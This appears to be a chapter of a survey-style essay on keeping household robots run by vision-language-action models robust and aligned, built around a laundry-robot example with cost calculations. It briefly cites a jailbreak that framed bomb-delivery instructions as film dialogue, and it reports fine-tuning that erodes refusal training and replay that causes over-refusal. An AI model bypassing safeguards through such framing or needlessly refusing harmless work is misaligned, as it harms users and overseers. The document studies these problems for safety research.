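Better cameras would not fix every failure, because a policy can have the right information and not use it. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes shortcut learning, in which a policy relies on a correlation that is easier to learn than the intended rule and fails once the conditions change. In an example from *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025), a robot learns to pick up an object that always appears against the same background texture, and its actions come to depend on the texture. An ideal policy would satisfy

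P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

where a is the action, u is the feature that ought to decide it and v is the feature that merely accompanied it. Once the policy knows u, changing v should make no difference.

For the laundry robot, u is whether someone is in the bedroom, and v could be whether the door is closed. If the people in the training flat always shut the door when they slept and left it open otherwise, "keep out of occupied bedrooms" and "keep out of bedrooms with closed doors" fit every recording equally well, and a door is much easier to see than a person under a duvet. In a home where the bedroom is still occupied on 40% of trips but the sleeper leaves the door open half the time, a robot that learned the door rule intrudes on 20% of all trips. This happens even if its vision system detects every sleeper, because its policy never learned to use that information.

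Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, produced this kind of failure on a real robot arm. They trained π0 on two tasks, each filmed from a different camera position. When they asked for the second task with the camera in the first position, the arm did the first task, because the model had learned to choose its task by the viewpoint. In tests with the pairings switched, it succeeded only 20% of the time.

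They trace the problem to the way researchers assemble large robot datasets from many smaller ones, each from a single laboratory with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. If two such collections have nothing in common, and features u and v vary independently within each, the strength of the false link between u and v in the combined data is

I = 4 ÷ (C + 4)

Here I ranges from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link), and C is the total variety of u and v within the two collections, in bits. If each collection has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is perfect. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, each feature contributes 2 bits in each collection, so C is 8 and the link falls to 1/3. The link never reaches zero while the collections stay separate, because you can always tell from the viewpoint which collection a recording came from.

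### When the reward stops matching the value

Reward-based training can fail in a different way, because designers often cannot measure the value they care about. Instead, they reward a proxy, something measurable that usually goes with that value. Suppose they protect privacy in a simulator by subtracting points whenever the robot passes within two metres of a moving person. If all the simulated residents are up and about, the robot learns to give people space, and the score matches the value well. At night in a real home, the residents lie still. The robot can detect a sleeper correctly and still roll past the bed, because it lost points in training only for passing close to people who were moving.

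The two failures need different fixes. In the bedroom door case, the demonstrations were correct but the robot learned the wrong rule from them, so adding recordings of people sleeping with the door open would help. The proxy failure requires the designers to change the score, because it has no penalty for disturbing sleeping people. Adding sleeping people to the simulator would not fix that.

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that a robot trained on a task reward can be much less safe than another robot with a similar success rate. The paper compares its method, which limits safety costs during training, with FLaRe, which uses reinforcement learning to improve task performance. The costs count violations such as damaging fragile objects or touching dangerous equipment. On tasks that involved finding and picking up an object, FLaRe succeeded 60.5% of the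 time with an average cost of 43.4, while SafeVLA succeeded 63.7% of the time with an average cost of 8.1. On simpler pick-up tasks, FLaRe succeeded 91.2% of the time and SafeVLA 92.8%, but FLaRe's cost was 19 times as high.

This comparison doesn't detect a proxy that works in training but fails later. *SafeVLA* reports that its model's safe behaviour carries over to changed conditions, but *VLSA* warns that VLAs may still move erratically or unsafely in scenes unlike those they trained on.

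### Varied data and randomised simulation

The most direct remedy is to train on more varied conditions, which is easy in a simulator because a program can change the lighting, textures, camera and layout for each attempt. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful recordings this way and used them to further train a version of OpenVLA-OFT. Its overall success rate on the altered tasks rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The gain was much larger with a changed camera (55.6% to 92.8%) than with an unusual starting pose (21.7% to 30.3%). The training covered the same kinds of change as the test, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model would handle changes that nobody anticipated.

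*On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (Guo et al., 2026) reports that its robustness training raised success by 12.6 percentage points on π0 and 10.4 on OpenVLA across 17 simulated disturbances. It also provides some evidence from a physical robot arm, where the method was tested under four types of disturbance. The method beat π0 by 65.6 points when both had 25 demonstrations, and by 30 points when demonstrations were plentiful.

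More varied training data can also make a model perform worse. Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions in a simulated dataset from two to ten but gave each task its own position. The model's success on new pairings of task and camera position fell to zero, because every extra viewpoint was another reliable clue to the task. On their real arm, adding recordings of a third object, filmed from both camera positions, raised success from 20% to 75% and eliminated the use of viewpoint as a shortcut. Artificially generated views from the other camera position raised success to 55%.

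A bridge for the laundry robot would be recordings of occupied bedrooms with open doors and empty bedrooms with closed ones. A thousand more recordings from flats where sleepers shut the door would add variety in furniture but leave the misleading cue in place. Building a bridge requires knowing which cue to break, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify the specific shortcuts that models learn from very large datasets. Another approach is to change what the model learns internally. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports that shaping the internal prediction used to control the robot reduced the drop in success when camera, lighting and background changed.

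Randomising a simulator helps a robot follow a value reliably only if the simulator includes the situations that the value concerns. SafeVLA drew on 150,000 indoor scenes and deliberately included dangerous situations, such as obstacles that the robot had seen earlier but could no longer see. A guest who went to bed ten minutes ago behind a now-closed door presents a similar problem. But if every simulated bedroom were empty, the robot would learn nothing about sleeping people, however much the rooms varied. Social meaning is even harder to randomise, since a closed door does not mean the same thing in every household. The survey that TranSpread describes warns that good laboratory results may not transfer to culturally diverse settings.

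### More sensors

Training cannot recover information that the camera never captured. In *Safe-Night VLA* (2026), Yu, Zhou and colleagues gave a robot arm thermal and depth cameras as well as an ordinary colour camera. The arm had to pick out a hot or cold water bottle from two that looked identical, and dig a warm chicken wing out from under half a centimetre of cat litter. They simulated dim light by darkening the colour images. All versions of the system also had a safety filter that blocked movements into known obstacles.

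| Cameras | Bottle, normal light | Bottle, dim light | Buried object, normal light | Buried object, dim light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 42% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Colour and depth | 38% | 12% | 24% | 2% |
| Colour and thermal | 86% | 22% | 66% | 48% |
| All three | 82% | 64% | 78% | 72% |

The thermal camera made the biggest difference in normal light, but in dim light the arm also needed depth data, which suggests that it still had to detect shapes to use the thermal data. Yu and colleagues designed the tasks to expose the blind spots of colour cameras, so the benefit of extra sensors would be smaller in ordinary work. Extra sensors also did not always help. In a mirror test in normal light without the safety filter, the arm ignored the reflected object in 12 of 20 trials with colour and thermal cameras, but in only 4 when depth was added.

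These thermal camera tests involved only objects, although finding people in the dark is an obvious use for such a camera. The wing was at about 50°C under a thin layer of litter. A sleeping person is cooler and lies under a duvet, which traps heat. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that thermal input can't help when there is too little contrast between the target and its background.

Suppose a thermal sensor misses 20% of occupants and the laundry robot stays out if either sensor detects someone. If the two sensors fail independently, both miss 30% × 20% = 6% of occupants in dim light, and the robot intrudes on 2.4% of trips instead of 12% with the camera alone. If the camera also misses everyone the thermal sensor misses, perhaps because a thick duvet hides them from both, the robot intrudes on 8%. The benefit therefore depends on choosing sensors with different weaknesses. The robot will also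 take more needless detours, for example when a warm cat is on the bed.

*SafeDojo* points out that this approach requires special sensors or separate processing for each type of data. In homes it also raises a privacy problem, because a robot that can find people under their bedding is also better at watching them. A low-resolution heat sensor that registers only whether a room is occupied might be an acceptable compromise, since it would reveal much less than a video of the bedroom.

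### Knowing how reliable a sighting is

Even with good sensors, the robot will sometimes be wrong about whether a room is empty, so it helps if it can estimate how likely it is to be wrong. A calibrated robot's stated probabilities match how often it is right. About 90% of the rooms it calls 90% likely to be empty should be empty. In the bedroom example, a calibrated robot that sees nobody would put the chance of an occupant at about 3% in good light and 17% in dim light. A robot that reports 3% in both cases is overconfident in dim light, where it intrudes most.

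A robot needs calibrated confidence in its perception to apply its values well. If it treats "I see nobody" as certain, giving privacy more weight will not change what it does. A robot that correctly estimates a one-in-six chance that someone is asleep can weigh that risk against the 30 seconds it would save by going ahead, or ask someone.

The evidence for this remedy is thinner than for the others. According to TranSpread, the survey states that a trustworthy robot must recognise when it is uncertain and fall back safely, but this is a recommendation, not a test result. LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-MOR measure whether robots succeed, not whether the models could have predicted their own failures. Calibration can also fail under a distribution shift. If engineers set the robot's 3% by checking its guesses in well-lit rooms, the figure will be wrong when the lamp is off, unless the robot also takes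 the light into account.

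## Deciding when the robot is unsure

In dim light, a well-calibrated laundry robot that detects nobody in the bedroom estimates about a 17% chance that someone is there. It can go in, take the detour or ask somebody. The best choice depends on the downsides of each option and on what the robot is unsure about.

### Doubts about facts and doubts about values

The robot may not know whether the guest is in the bedroom. It can find out by listening at the door, checking a thermal sensor or asking anyone who saw him go out. Or it may see him reading on the bed but not know whether he minds a robot rolling past. A better camera won't help with that. The guest has to tell the robot, or show it by what he does, and the owner can't reliably answer for him. If he says he doesn't mind, that could hold for the rest of his stay, whereas a report that he is out may be wrong by the evening.

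When the doubt is about a fact, the robot should check its own sensors before it interrupts anyone. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) simulated a robot arm whose failures had known causes, such as a weak grip or a heavy object. When the object slipped out of the gripper, a classifier trained on force readings identified the cause correctly 99% of the time, compared with 55% for the best one trained on camera images. Asking a person what went wrong would interrupt them for information the robot's wrist sensor had already recorded. Sensors can't resolve doubts about people's preferences in the same way, because none of them records whether the guest minds.

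### When a question is worth asking

Suppose that walking in on someone costs 10, in whatever unit the household likes, the detour costs 3 and a question to the owner costs 1. Crossing an empty bedroom costs nothing, and the owner always knows the answer and tells the truth. If p is the probability that the room is occupied, the average costs are:

- 10p for entering
- 3 for the detour
- 1 + 3p for asking, because the robot pays for the question and then takes the detour only if someone is there

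Asking has the lowest expected loss when p is between 1/7 and 2/3. Its expected loss equals that of entering at 1/7 and that of detouring at 2/3.

| Chance that the room is occupied | Enter | Detour | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% (sees nobody, good light) | 0.32 | 3 | 1.10 | Enter |
| 16.7% (sees nobody, dim light) | 1.67 | 3 | 1.50 | Ask |
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 2.50 | Ask |
| 80% | 8 | 3 | 3.40 | Detour |

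*Value of Information* (2026) gives the general rule that an agent should ask only if it expects the answer to improve its decision by more than the penalty for asking. Here the answer is worth most when p is 0.3, where entering and detouring have the same expected penalty and the robot has no reason to prefer either. Even there the answer saves only 2.1, so asking is never worthwhile if its penalty is higher than that.

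The calculation treats the penalty of 10 for intruding as known, but that number is a guess about what someone values. If the sleeper would rate the intrusion at 40, asking is better than entering once p exceeds 1/37, or about 2.7%, so the robot should ask even in good light. Better sensing would not reveal that the penalty was wrong.

Let q be the chance that the guest reading on the bed minds the robot entering. The robot will make 20 trips during his stay, and he is too polite to complain unless asked. The expected loss is 200q if the robot enters every time, 60 if it always takes the detour, and 1 + 60q if it asks once. Asking is best when q is between about 0.7% and 98%. So it nearly always makes sense to ask about a lasting preference, and to ask early. The answer to a question about who is in the room helps with only one trip, so the robot should ask only if the benefit on that trip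 outweighs the loss from asking.

The owner may also be wrong. If she says the room is empty one time in five when someone is in it, asking has an expected loss of 1 + 4.4p and is better than entering only when p is above 18%. In dim light the robot would then enter without asking. If the only person at home is the one who may be asleep, the robot can't ask without risking waking them, so it has to choose between entering and the detour. At 17%, entering again has the lower expected loss. Anyone who finds that unacceptable probably thinks that a loss of 10 is too low, or that privacy shouldn't be traded against time like this.

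### Too many questions

The owner may hardly mind the robot's first question of the day, but the sixth is a nuisance. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) account for this in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, where a cooking robot asks questions such as whether someone wants red or white sauce. The penalty for interrupting is highest just after a question, then falls linearly to a minimum. The robot asks only when its uncertainty about the person's goal outweighs that penalty.

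Suppose the laundry robot's penalty for asking a question is 2.5 immediately after the previous question and falls steadily to 1 over an hour. In dim light the answer is worth 1.17, so the robot asks only if about 53 minutes have passed. Before then, it enters the room without asking. If the chance that the room is occupied were 50%, it would take the detour instead. So when that chance is low, avoiding an interruption to the owner can mean disturbing someone asleep in the room. A designer who raises the penalty for questions should check who else it affects.

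Using a single penalty for an interruption also hides some useful options. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), which models agents competing for one person's limited attention, assigns separate penalties to the interruption, the time the person spends answering and each period the task waits. Because laundry can wait, a robot could save its questions about it and ask the owner all of them at breakfast, but it can't delay a question when it has just heard somebody fall.

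Some scoring rules penalise a robot for asking questions, regardless of what is at stake. *PACT* (2026) divides a robot's accuracy by one plus the number of questions it asks per step. A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks a question every two steps scores 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.6. One that never asks and is right 70% of the time scores 0.7, even if its extra mistakes wake people up.

There is also evidence that current models don't weigh these penalties by themselves. Pathak and Krishna's benchmark gave a penalty of 1 for a correct repair, 11 for a wrong one (including the eventual correct repair) and 3 for a question. The simulated person answered correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% of the time and wrongly 5% of the time. Under these conditions, a robot should ask if its own diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. If the penalty for a question is 1, that threshold rises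 to 82%; at 6 it falls to 24%, and at 10 the robot should never ask. The open vision-language models given this choice did not adjust how often they asked when the penalty for a question changed fourfold. Their stated confidence didn't predict whether they were right either. Pathak and Krishna conclude that engineers should base the decision on measured accuracy and explicit penalties, which seems right, at least for the 7- to 16-billion-parameter models they tested.

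### Asking when more than one action remains

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system in which the user chooses a success rate and nobody has to set a penalty for asking questions. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

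A language model proposes four next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence score, and KnowNo keeps every option whose score passes a threshold. If only one option remains, the robot does it. If several remain, the robot asks a person to choose, and the person stops the robot if the right option is missing.

The threshold is set from past cases in which people have labelled the right action. Suppose the designers collect 19 laundry situations and record the model's confidence in the right action for each. They want the robot to keep the right action among its options at least 90% of the time. Conformal prediction then sets the threshold at the second-lowest of the 19 scores, say 0.22. In a new situation from the same source, the right action's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking.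 The right action is excluded only if its score is one of the lowest two, which has a 10% chance.

On one trip the model might give 0.55 to the hall, 0.35 to the bedroom and 0.10 to leaving the basket on the landing. Two options pass, so the robot asks. If the hall scored 0.85 and nothing else reached 0.22, the robot would take the hall without asking. In general, for a chosen error rate ε,

P(the right action is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

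This holds no matter how poor the model's confidence scores are. When Ren and colleagues swapped in GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options, KnowNo still reached its 85% target, but it asked for help 86% of the time instead of 67%.

The guarantee assumes that the new situations and the labelled ones are independent draws from the same distribution. It therefore doesn't cover a robot that is calibrated in one flat and sold to another household, or one whose owner starts working nights. Ren and colleagues also assume that the person answers faithfully, that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, and that the robot can carry out the step it chooses. If the description leaves out a sleeping person, the method doesn't protect them, and the same is true of AutoRT's written rules.

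The guarantee holds only on average, like the limit on average cost. If one trip in five is at night, a robot that is always right by day and right only half the time at night still meets a 90% target. Whoever labelled the examples also decided what counts as right, which may again leave out the guest.

On real robots, KnowNo succeeded about as often as its target required, but it frequently asked for help. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the model knew. With a 75% target, it succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, against 38% for a version that never asked. It asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method with the same rate of correct plans needed help at 72% of steps. Overall, Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with. They made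 the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so ordinary chores should require fewer questions.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions the robot asks. *Introspective Planning* (2024) improves the model's reasoning before calibration and reports fewer unnecessary questions while keeping the guarantee. It still treats the options as mutually exclusive, because an attempt to allow several right answers produced very cautious sets of options. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planner itself so that it needs less help. KnowNo's method applies to a planner that chooses among written steps, and *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) extends the idea to VLAs. It uses complete runs of a task to calibrate the threshold for asking, since one doubtful movement can change the rest of the run.

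As Pathak and Krishna point out, KnowNo guarantees coverage but doesn't minimise cost. It applies the same threshold however serious a mistake would be, whether the robot is choosing between two sock drawers or between the hall and an occupied bedroom. A household robot probably needs both KnowNo and a cost calculation, with the calculation used for the few choices that could seriously hurt or upset someone.

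### Filters that correct a command

A robot about to run into a bed has no time to ask. Engineers can add a safety filter, which checks each motor command just before the robot carries it out and changes the command if it would take the robot out of a safe region. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the standard mathematics. The designer defines a function h of the robot's state x that is zero or more inside the safe region and negative outside it. The filter then permits only commands for which

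rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The robot may approach the edge of the region, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. Of the permitted commands, the filter picks the one nearest to the original.

Suppose the laundry robot must stay at least 1 metre from an occupied bed. Then h is its distance from the bed in metres minus 1, and α(h) could be 0.5h per second. If the planner sends the robot straight at the bed at 0.6 metres per second, the filter changes nothing until the robot is 2.2 metres away. At 1.5 metres it cuts the speed to 0.25 metres per second, and at 1 metre the robot stops. If a slipping wheel leaves the robot at 0.9 metres, the same condition makes it back away. Ames and colleagues show that a robot that starts inside the region stays there if h meets certain conditions and the model of the robot's motion is accurate. The filter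 doesn't depend on how the planner works, so the planner can be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

Distance suits this method because a sensor can measure it and engineers can predict how a command will change it. Contact force is harder to model, but it is also a number with a limit. Dignity isn't such a quantity, and no set of robot positions separates respectful treatment from humiliating treatment. When a care robot lifts a patient's blanket, for example, the movement may be identical whether or not the patient has agreed, and whether the door is shut or a visitor is watching.

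*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides robot safety along similar lines. Action safety concerns physical limits, decision safety concerns whether an action suits the context, and human-centred safety concerns people's intentions, norms and expectations. A barrier function handles physical limits well, and it can also enforce some contextual rules if another system first turns them into geometry. For example, in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024), a language model uses what is in the scene to set limits on where the arm may carry an object relative to others, how it should behave near them and how it should hold its gripper.

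Parts of dignity can be translated into requirements in the same way. A designer could require the camera to point away from the bed or keep the robot outside a closed bathroom door. But somebody has to decide that dignity requires these measures, and a robot could obey all of them while talking loudly about a patient's incontinence in front of her visitors.

### Rules that depend on the scene

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond alignment* that robots run by foundation models (large general-purpose models such as VLMs) need layered safeguards that take context into account. In a Penn Engineering news article about the paper, *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), senior author George Pappas says that chatbots can generally refuse harmful requests, but a robot has to notice when a reasonable request becomes dangerous because of what is in the room.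 For example, pouring hot water is fine if it goes into a mug but not if it lands on someone's hand.

The paper recommends three defences: more explicit written rules for the model, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data that includes safety information. The case for several checks is strong because a single check can fail completely. In an earlier attack that the paper cites, researchers got a robot to deliver an explosive device by presenting the instructions as film dialogue.

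*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system of this kind built by some of the same researchers. CORE writes its safety rules while the robot is moving. A VLM looks at the camera image and names safe areas, such as the floor, and unsafe ones, such as the space around a wet-floor sign. A second model finds those objects in the image, and a depth camera places them on a map. A barrier function then keeps the robot out of the unsafe areas.

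CORE was tested in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential street. In half of the 60 trials, the planned route broke an unwritten rule, for example by crossing a line of traffic cones.

| Source of the rules | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 100% | 96.6% |
| CORE | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Rules a language model wrote before the trial | 93.3% | 16.6% |
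| Obstacle avoidance only | 100% | 0% |

All four versions used the same barrier function, and their failures came from choosing the wrong rule or putting it in the wrong place, not from enforcing a rule badly. The filter's mathematics is therefore not the weakest part of such a system. The VLM was also slow. It needed about 4 seconds per image on the hardware used for timing, and in some failed trials the right rule arrived after the robot had crossed the line. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers 2 metres in 4 seconds, enough to pass through a bedroom door.

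On a real four-legged robot in a laboratory, CORE completed 86.6% of safe tasks and prevented 86.6% of unsafe ones. Ravichandran and colleagues also calculate a guarantee that 90% of journeys will be safe. This guarantee depends on their estimate of how often the VLM detects danger, and on the system recognising an unsafe area before the robot enters it. The tests concerned hazards and rules about where to walk. A rule such as "keep away from an occupied bed" would fit the system easily, but nobody has shown that the system would infer such a rule.

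### When stopping does harm

A robot can't safely stop every time it is in doubt, because stopping can cause harm. Stopping used to be mostly harmless. Robey told Penn Engineering that robots could often shut down at preset limits because engineers could anticipate most of the risks. But in a home or hospital, a robot that stops while lifting a patient leaves them hanging in the air, and one that stops in a doorway during a fire blocks the way out.

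Filters can also stop a robot unintentionally. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies "undesired equilibria", points other than the goal where a filtered robot can come to rest. If an obstacle lies directly between the robot and its goal, the planner may keep commanding it forward while the filter keeps reducing that command to zero, leaving the robot stuck until something changes. The delay is a nuisance if the robot is carrying laundry, but it could be dangerous if the robot is bringing someone an inhaler.

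False alarms have the same effect. On the real robot, CORE completed 86.6% of safe tasks, so it blocked about one harmless task in seven. One of those failures came from an overly cautious rule, and the others from objects that the system misplaced or misidentified. A refusal may also reflect the order of the answer options rather than caution. Some of the VLMs in Pathak and Krishna's study declined to diagnose 78% to 100% of failures when "cannot be determined" was the last option in the list. Moving it to the top cut this to between 0% and 6% in three of the six combinations of model and failure type tested.

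The robot should therefore weigh the harm of doing nothing along with the other harms. Suppose it is in the hall and hears a thump from the bedroom. Going in on somebody who is fine does 10 units of harm, and staying out when somebody has fallen does 100. The robot should go in once the chance of a fall exceeds 10 ÷ 110, or about 9%. If the thump alone suggests a 5% chance, the robot should knock first. Suppose people who have fallen fail to answer 60% of the time, and people who are fine fail to answer 20% of the time. If nobody answers, the chance of a fall rises to about 14%, and the robot should open the door.

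How safe it is to stop also depends on how far the robot has got in its task. Waiting before it opens the bedroom door delays the task by a few seconds. But if it becomes unsure halfway through lifting a patient, the safest response is usually to lower them back onto the bed and only then call a nurse. Designers therefore need to choose a fallback for each stage of a task.

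## Learning for years without losing skills or values

A household that keeps its laundry robot for ten years will want to teach it new chores. Each round of training changes the same network that keeps the robot out of occupied bedrooms, so a robot that learns to load the dishwasher may become more likely to disturb people.

### What "sustainable" can mean

Sustainable learning can mean learning new things without losing old ones. Most research on continual learning, in which a model learns tasks one after another, is about this, though it rarely uses the word "sustainable". The term can also mean learning without using too much data, energy or human effort. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) address both meanings. They want robots to keep their skills, and they reject retraining from scratch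 on all past data because it takes too much computation.

"Sustainable" can also refer to environmental goals. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) uses it this way, discussing environmental sustainability as a value that may gain importance. These goals can conflict with retaining skills and values. Retraining a robot from scratch every week might prevent it from forgetting anything, but it would use a lot of electricity.

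### Measuring what a robot forgets

A neural network stores its skills in shared weights. Training it on a new chore changes those weights to improve performance on that chore, and ordinary training does nothing to protect the skills it learned earlier. Researchers call the resulting loss of old skills catastrophic forgetting.

Backward transfer measures it. Let c(j, k) be the score on task j after training on task k. After k tasks, backward transfer is the average change on the earlier ones since the robot learned them:

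BWT = Σ (c(j, k) − c(j, j)) ÷ (k − 1), summed over j = 1 to k − 1

A negative result means forgetting. A positive one means that later training improved the old skills.

Suppose the laundry robot learns three new chores. Its success rate on the chores it already knew rises from 70% to 85%, while its pass rate on privacy tests falls from 96% to 81%. Backward transfer is +15 points for the chores and −15 points for privacy. An engineer who averaged the two would get 0 and might conclude that nothing had changed, although the robot now fails 19 privacy tests in 100 instead of 4. Each value therefore needs its own tests and score.

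The comparison also has to go back further than the previous version. If privacy fell by 5 points with each chore, a manufacturer that let every update lose up to 5 points against the previous version would approve all three, even though privacy had fallen by 15 points in total.

### Replay, penalties and adapters

The simplest protection is experience replay, which mixes some recordings of old tasks into the training on a new one. Zhu and colleagues tested it on physical robot arms with the VLA π0.5. The model learned a sequence of five one-armed tasks, such as stacking bowls and folding a towel, and a separate sequence of five two-armed tasks, such as folding a T-shirt. They scored performance from 0 to 100, giving credit for each completed step.

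| Training method | One arm: final score | One arm: BWT | Two arms: final score | Two arms: BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each new task alone | 31.4 | −81.0 | 38.3 | −68.6 |
| New task with replay | 97.2 | +1.5 | 97.2 | +1.9 |
| All five tasks at once | 82.6 | – | 83.2 | – |

Replay even beat training on all the tasks together for the same number of steps, though longer joint training might have closed the gap. Replay needed few recordings, and by the end the store held only 20 of the 500 demonstrations of each one-armed task. How often training used the recordings mattered more than how many were stored. Backward transfer was −21.1 with old recordings in 5% of training steps and +8.7 with them in 50%, but at 50% the robot learned new tasks less well, so the researchers settled on 20%.

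That setting failed when one-armed and two-armed tasks alternated. Learning a one-armed task damaged the two-armed skills, partly because the training suppressed movements of the idle arm. Zhu and colleagues raised replay to 30% and drew two-armed recordings twice as often, which brought average backward transfer to −2.7 over ten tasks. A robot could similarly lose a value that a new chore doesn't involve. For example, if it learns to wash dishes in a kitchen where nobody sleeps, nothing in that training reinforces what it knew about sleeping people.

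Weight penalties avoid storing old recordings. The best-known method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how important each weight θᵢ was to the old task and then minimises

loss on the new task + (λ ÷ 2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

where Fᵢ is the weight's importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight of importance 10 by 0.1 adds as much to the penalty as moving a weight of importance 0.1 by 1. Training can therefore make large changes only where the old task hardly depends on them.

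The method did little for large robot models in Liu and colleagues' *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026). The table shows how many percentage points two VLAs lost on earlier tasks in two groups of LIBERO simulations, averaged over all later stages of training. A negative number means the model improved.

| Model and tasks | No protection | Weight penalty | Replay |
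|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-Object | 69.6 | 60.8 | −0.7 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 56.2 | 54.3 | −7.0 |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO-Object | 75.2 | 76.6 | 0.4 |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO-10 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 8.2 |

The resistance in the title therefore depends on replaying old data. With 20% of the old data stored, π0 and GR00T N1.5 lost almost nothing on average across four groups of tasks, while a small model without pretraining lost 24.5 points. With 2% stored, the large models lost 10 to 20 points and small ones 40 to 50. Liu and colleagues also found that a few steps of extra training quickly restored skills that had seemed lost, so some of the knowledge must have survived. This quick recovery is useful for a skill like folding towels, but it's less reassuring for privacy, because the robot may disturb several people before anyone notices that it needs the extra training.

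Developers can instead freeze the main network and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each task, so learning a new chore cannot overwrite an old one. This works well for separate skills, but a value such as privacy applies to every chore. If the robot learned to respect privacy only through its laundry adapter, its dishwasher adapter won't include that training. Even if the frozen network was trained to respect privacy, a new adapter can still change how the robot acts on that training.

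Replay seems the best of these methods, but it creates a privacy problem. To remember how to behave around sleeping people, the robot needs recordings of people in bedrooms. These could come from simulated scenes or actors, which would be better than storing video of the family for ten years.

### Remembering only in familiar conditions

A robot can still pass its original tests after losing much of its ability to do the same tasks under other conditions. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) repeated the replay experiment with π0 and again found almost no forgetting on the original LIBERO tasks. On the same tasks under the altered conditions of LIBERO-Plus, the model lost 40 to 48 points in three groups of tasks and 16 in the fourth, where its score was probably lower to begin with. Success often fell to about zero after the model had learned only one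 or two more tasks.

This loss was in addition to the usual effect of a distribution shift. Just after learning a task, the model could perform it in some altered scenes, but it lost that ability as it learned other tasks. Its stored recordings all came from the original scenes, so replay had rehearsed the task only under those conditions.

Ruiz and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the network. The part that processes images changed little, while the parts that combine images with language and produce movements changed more. They trained a simple readout to recover the positions of the gripper and the object from the network's internal signals. A readout trained on ordinary scenes failed on altered ones, but one trained on altered scenes recovered much of the position information. The signals apparently still contained this information, but in a form the rest of the model could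 no longer use.

The experiment measured only task success. If privacy behaves the same way, the laundry robot could keep its 96% score in the bright flat where its makers test it but respect privacy far less often in a dim one. Both the stored recordings and the tests after each update should therefore cover a range of the conditions that affect whether the robot upholds the value, such as lighting.

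### Safety training that wears off

Language models provide the clearest evidence that learning harmless things can damage good behaviour. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat safety as the first task in a sequence and measure how much of it remains after the second. They trained the LLaMA2-7B model to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 maths problems. Afterwards it complied with 66.0% of harmful requests. When they fine-tuned it on the sentiment of film reviews instead, it complied with 6.2%.

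Weight penalties reduced compliance after the maths training only to 44.8%. A form of replay using 250 safety examples reduced it to 0.5%. This method stores the safe model's raw output scores for each example and trains the new model to reproduce them, a technique called distillation. The model's maths score fell from 24.8% to 22.0%.

Replay can also make a model refuse too much. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two language models on coding, German summarisation and science questions in different orders. Without protection, both ended up complying with more harmful requests than at the start. On one, Mistral-7B, replaying written examples of good answers cut harmful compliance to 51.1 points below the original level but raised refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous by 53.4 points. Distillation alone changed both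 figures by only about 5 points.

Distillation keeps the original model's faults as well as its strengths, so it suits a manufacturer only if the original was good enough. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also found that when the two kinds of replay were combined, refusals rose but scores on the new tasks stayed similar. A household robot could likewise do its chores as well as before while refusing to bring the cook a knife, so its makers would also need to test for needless refusals.

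Adding safety examples to training doesn't always preserve safe behaviour. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) attributes this to stock refusals, which teach a model to give nearly the same answer to very different harmful requests, a habit it learns easily but also loses easily. Behaviour learned from recordings of a robot that always turns round at the same bedroom door might be lost just as easily. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that most continual-learning methods were designed to protect task performance, not alignment.

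### The evidence from robots

The closest robot experiment is *HazardArena* by Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026). It pairs safe tasks with dangerous ones that need the same movements, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. The researchers fine-tuned four VLAs on safe tasks alone. As the models became more skilful, they also completed more of the dangerous tasks.

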